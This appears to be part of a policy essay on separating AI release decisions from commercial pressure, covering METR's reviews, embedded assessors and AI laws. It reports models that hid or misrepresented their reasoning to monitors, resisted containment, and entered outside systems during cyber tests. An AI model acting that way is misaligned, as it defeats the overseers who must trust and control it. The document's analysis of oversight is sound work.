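Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), reports that by late November many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

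Employees who knew the models well told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Two dozen sources are enough to show that people at both companies share the concern, but not how common it is among thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. But Marks, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, said that the more senior employees were, the more worried they were. Marks told Fortune (2026) that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, some people who advise on approvals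 or make them have these doubts.

Some insiders want AI companies to keep their strongest models internal. The companies would lose sales but still have a commercial motive, because they could use the models to speed up their own research and sell the results. An approver who refuses a public release but allows unrestricted internal use may be choosing the more profitable option.

### How to recognise an independent refusal

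A company that holds back a model may be acting on its approvers' judgement or on its commercial interest, and both often favour the same decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom, who considered OpenAI's August effort legitimate but added that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing for potentially record-breaking stock-market listings, and had to convince investors that they were growing and governments that they were safe. Anthropic has since gone public.

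A shortage of computing power can also reduce the revenue a company loses by pausing training, if some of the machines used for training can serve waiting customers instead. In September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. Around the same time, demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

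| Decision | What the company gave up | Another reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Two weeks of some training, and a later Astra release | A public break-in and departing safety staff |
| OpenAI's second pause | Eleven days of training its most capable models | Pressure from lawmakers after earlier incidents |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | Earlier sales of a more persistent model | A White House meeting with AI executives the next day |
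| Anthropic's Model 2 | Possible sales | The company called it an exploratory model |

A refusal is stronger evidence that approvers are independent when commercially minded approvers would have been less likely to refuse. Suppose an observer thinks a company's approvers are equally likely to be independent or to follow its commercial interest. After a public break-in, independent approvers might pause training 90% of the time, and commercially minded ones 60% of the time because customers and governments expect it. A pause then raises the probability that the approvers are independent from 50% to only 60%. Now suppose the approvers stop a profitable model before any incident, in the week a competitor launches. If independent approvers would do this 60% of the time and commercially minded ones 5%, the probability rises to 92%.

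None of the 2026 cases is that clear. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI's own researchers objected to a specific model and managers held it back. But the evidence is weaker because OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone senior wanted to release the model anyway, or whether the researchers could have stopped the release if managers had disagreed with them.

A company could make its refusals easier to judge by recording the planned release date before the review starts, then publishing who refused, who wanted to go ahead, and what the delay cost. It also matters whether the person who refused still had the same job and budget a year later.

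The company could also test for commercial influence directly. Each approver would record a verdict on the technical evidence before learning the launch date, the expected revenue or a competitor's plans, and a second afterwards. If the second verdicts were more favourable mainly when a lot of money was at stake, commercial pressure would be the likely cause. Major releases are too rare to show such a pattern quickly, and senior approvers will usually know the launch date already. The method would work better for smaller model updates and requests to loosen safeguards, which come up often enough to compare.

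## Approvers outside the company

People outside an AI company have no manager who wants a model released, and they usually own no shares that will rise when it comes out. This makes them promising approvers, but most outsiders who now examine frontier models can't veto any decision.

An outsider's power depends on what has to happen after they find a problem. A reviewer who comments on whatever the company agrees to show has the least power. An auditor has slightly more, because they compare the company's conduct with a standard and can report that it fell short. A public body that the company must inform may also be able to investigate, impose fines or order changes. An outsider is an approver only if the company cannot proceed with the model when they refuse.

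### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with the report. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it concludes that none has, outside review is optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

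Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and anyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at Anthropic. These minimum rules don't exclude friends or former colleagues. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reasons to be candid, so it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies, though a firm that earned 90% of its income from them might still qualify.

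At least one reviewer sees each section of the report, and Anthropic may withhold material from reviewers only for legal reasons. The reviewers then publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning, and whether the public redactions hide anything important. They can't reveal confidential information, but they can criticise how Anthropic behaved during the review.

The timing of the external review is less favourable. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have normally approved the report before the directors receive it, and the reviewers' comments may arrive up to 37 days after that. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Earlier reviews would matter mainly when a case relies heavily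 on marginal risk, because the board and the Trust don't otherwise have to approve the report.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This audit could reveal that someone skipped an approval, but the reviewers don't assess whether the decisions were good. If the two officers signed every report without reading it, the company could still pass, much as the hospital wards complied with their double-checking rule.

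### METR's reviews of the August 2026 report

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer.

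METR, which had criticised Anthropic's staff survey, published a review of this part of the report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

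If a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, that reason gives less reassurance in later approvals as models get stronger, and the company has to rely more on the safeguards that METR doubted.

Material that Anthropic left out of the public version also affected METR's judgement. Some examples in it made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

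Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto over publication still makes outside reviews harder to interpret, because the public may never see the harshest ones.

METR had more access and better terms for its next review. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's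 early warning threshold. If experts can disagree about when a model crosses a threshold, the company shouldn't be the only one to decide whether a threshold has made outside review compulsory.

METR has now agreed with Anthropic three times, including in its review of the February report, that the risk was low, while disputing part of Anthropic's argument or evidence. Whether METR would have blocked any of the models as an approver depends on who had the burden of proof. It would presumably have let all of them through if it could block only models it thought dangerous, but it might well have refused approval on the evidence in the February and August reports if Anthropic had to prove that the model was safe. A law that gave outsiders a veto would have to specify who has the burden of proof.

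The two later reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July. If major models come out about every 110 days, as in the estimate Gomez and colleagues cite, reviews this slow will often arrive when the company is already deciding about the next model.

An outside review can help even before it is finished, because knowing that others will see its records may lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models had done, for cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, while preparing material for METR, staff found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which included a fourth case. Anthropic then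 searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before release. But a tester who sees only a nearly finished model can't observe what happened during training or how staff used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

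An embedded assessor works inside the company and can examine these things directly. An outsider who reads only the company's report will probably miss most of what the company missed, while one who can search the original records should miss less of it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that they have a clear way to escalate concerns.

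OpenAI's first programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Depending on what each needs, they may see model versions saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible.

Six Apollo Research staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.

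Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

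Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can refuse their requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

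OpenAI's protocol also provides for cooling-off periods. Such periods are usually meant to stop people from moving directly between the assessor and the company. Without one, an assessor who hoped to join OpenAI soon would have a reason to be lenient.

The publication rules protect OpenAI's secrets more than its reputation. OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo Research to redact confidential information, and both can explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo Research can publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal.

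Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be the most dangerous ones. The SSC will receive the findings in full. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because the committee can halt a release but otherwise gets most of its information from managers. Transluce can't block anything itself, so reporting directly to the committee gives it more power.

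The pilots are too new to judge by their findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the White House Accord, a separate set of commitments, but not Altman's pledge. He also considers the assessors credible and the investigations valuable.

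OpenAI has a fair reason to start small, since anyone given deep access could steal or leak something. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027. But all four assessments look mainly at models and the systems that test or monitor them. An assessor would also need to see who approved each release and who granted exemptions to find out whether OpenAI separates those duties.

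### What the law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring separated duties inside a company. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee, day-to-day management to the executives who run research and products, monitoring to an executive who runs neither, and checking to an internal auditor or someone similar.

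That would separate the people who create a risk from those who check it. But the monitoring executive doesn't need to consent to a release, and a company may comply in another way. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act is binding and lets the European Commission have a model restricted or withdrawn, but a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing one.

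California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing their internal governance and how they review risk assessments before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify who must make the decision, so a framework that left it to the chief executive alone could comply.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a company that writes a two-person rule into its framework turns a promise into a legal duty. This makes the rule more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep it out.

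Companies covered by SB 53 must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state learns something about models that the public may never see, but companies don't need its approval to use them.

The whistleblower rules in SB 53 may do more for separation of duties, because they protect approvers the company has overruled. They cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against such an employee for going to the attorney general or a federal authority if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk.

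Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors receive the reports at least quarterly, but anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. This partly fills the gap in Anthropic's framework over reports about the chief executive, but someone who answers to the chief executive could still investigate the complaint. These rules may not cover product engineers, though California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

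New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline helps the state respond, but the state still learns of an incident only after it has happened.

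Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. If auditors check who actually made each decision, they could find that a second approver never saw the evidence. But an annual audit would come after most of the decisions it examined.

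### The US government as an approver

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from sale. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

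OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 shows how a voluntary scheme can work like a veto. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' abilities before launch. At the government's request, it first released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Anthropic's models were still off the market at the time, so OpenAI had a strong reason to agree.

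A government has no job or share of the profits to lose by refusing approval, but it has its own interests. It buys AI for its armed forces and may want a dangerous model for itself. There is no evidence that Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department over military use led to the withdrawal in June, but a company in its position can't easily tell a safety decision from a punishment. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the testing scheme, which makes it hard for anyone else to tell either.

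One remedy is to apply separation of duties to the government as well. The office that tests models should not answer to the departments that buy them. It should publish its criteria and explain any refusal to the company in writing, and the company should be able to appeal to a court.

| Outside party | Role | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | Comments | No |
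| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Comment, with access to internal records | No, but at least one can report to the SSC, which can |
| Anthropic's annual procedural reviewer | Audits | No |
| Illinois's independent auditors, from 2028 | Audit | Audits alone do not |
| California, under SB 53 | Must be told about incidents and internal risks | No approval needed before release |
| European Commission | Must be told, and can investigate | Yes, but its consent is not needed before release |
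| US Commerce Department | Can block | Yes, when export controls apply |

### Dependence on the company

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, can't remove its supervisor for writing a harsh report. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

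METR's published reviews are some evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate", which an organisation that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But none of those reviews stopped a model, so they don't show whether METR would refuse approval if that would block a launch and might lose METR its access.

An outside assessor that refuses payment from the company, as Transluce does, removes one source of pressure, but the company still controls access. A law could remove that control by giving an assessor the right to enter, funding the work through a charge on all large developers, and having a public body choose the assessor. The assessor would then have less reason to worry about being invited back. Such a system would take time to build, and in the meantime voluntary arrangements can show what access assessors need.

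### Secrecy and delay

Confidentiality rules can hide how a company treats its reviewers' advice, though companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public, such as details that would help someone attack their systems. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method for testing its open-weight models, it compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considered the draft confidential. METR did so without changing its conclusions, but readers lost some evidence of whether the review had made a difference.

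OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, since announcing them early would help attackers. It is less suitable when an assessor finds that a model already in use is unsafe. In that case, the assessor could tell the SSC immediately and give the public the details later.

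Software can let a company and an outside evaluator run a test together without revealing their secrets to each other. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the company keeps its code for running the model secret and the evaluator keeps its grading code secret. The design breaks the code into small pieces and allows the hidden parts to call only approved functions that can't reach the network. The test runs in a protected environment, and only after both sides have signed off. The pilot fell short of the full design, but this is dual control in which neither the company nor the outsider has to trust the other's word.

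### Too few experts

The same few organisations assess most of the leading companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR has since worked on further assessments at two of them. An assessor that sees several companies can notice when one has fallen behind the others. But if METR's methods miss a danger, they may miss it at all four.

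There is also far too much material for people to read. In Anthropic's large search, an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which the company then had Claude review. A team of six, the size of Apollo Research's at OpenAI, would need more than 12 years to read them if each person read one a minute for 40 hours a week. Outside assessors therefore have to use AI too, preferably another developer's model. The EU's Code already allows for a shortage of assessors by letting a company go without an outside evaluation if it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

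Bringing in outsiders can also create dangers. In all four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was taking cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. As is usual in such tests, it was running without the cyber safeguards used in public versions. The UK's AI Security Institute has separately reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5. Before an outsider runs a dangerous model, a second person should confirm that it is isolated, just as one should inside the company.
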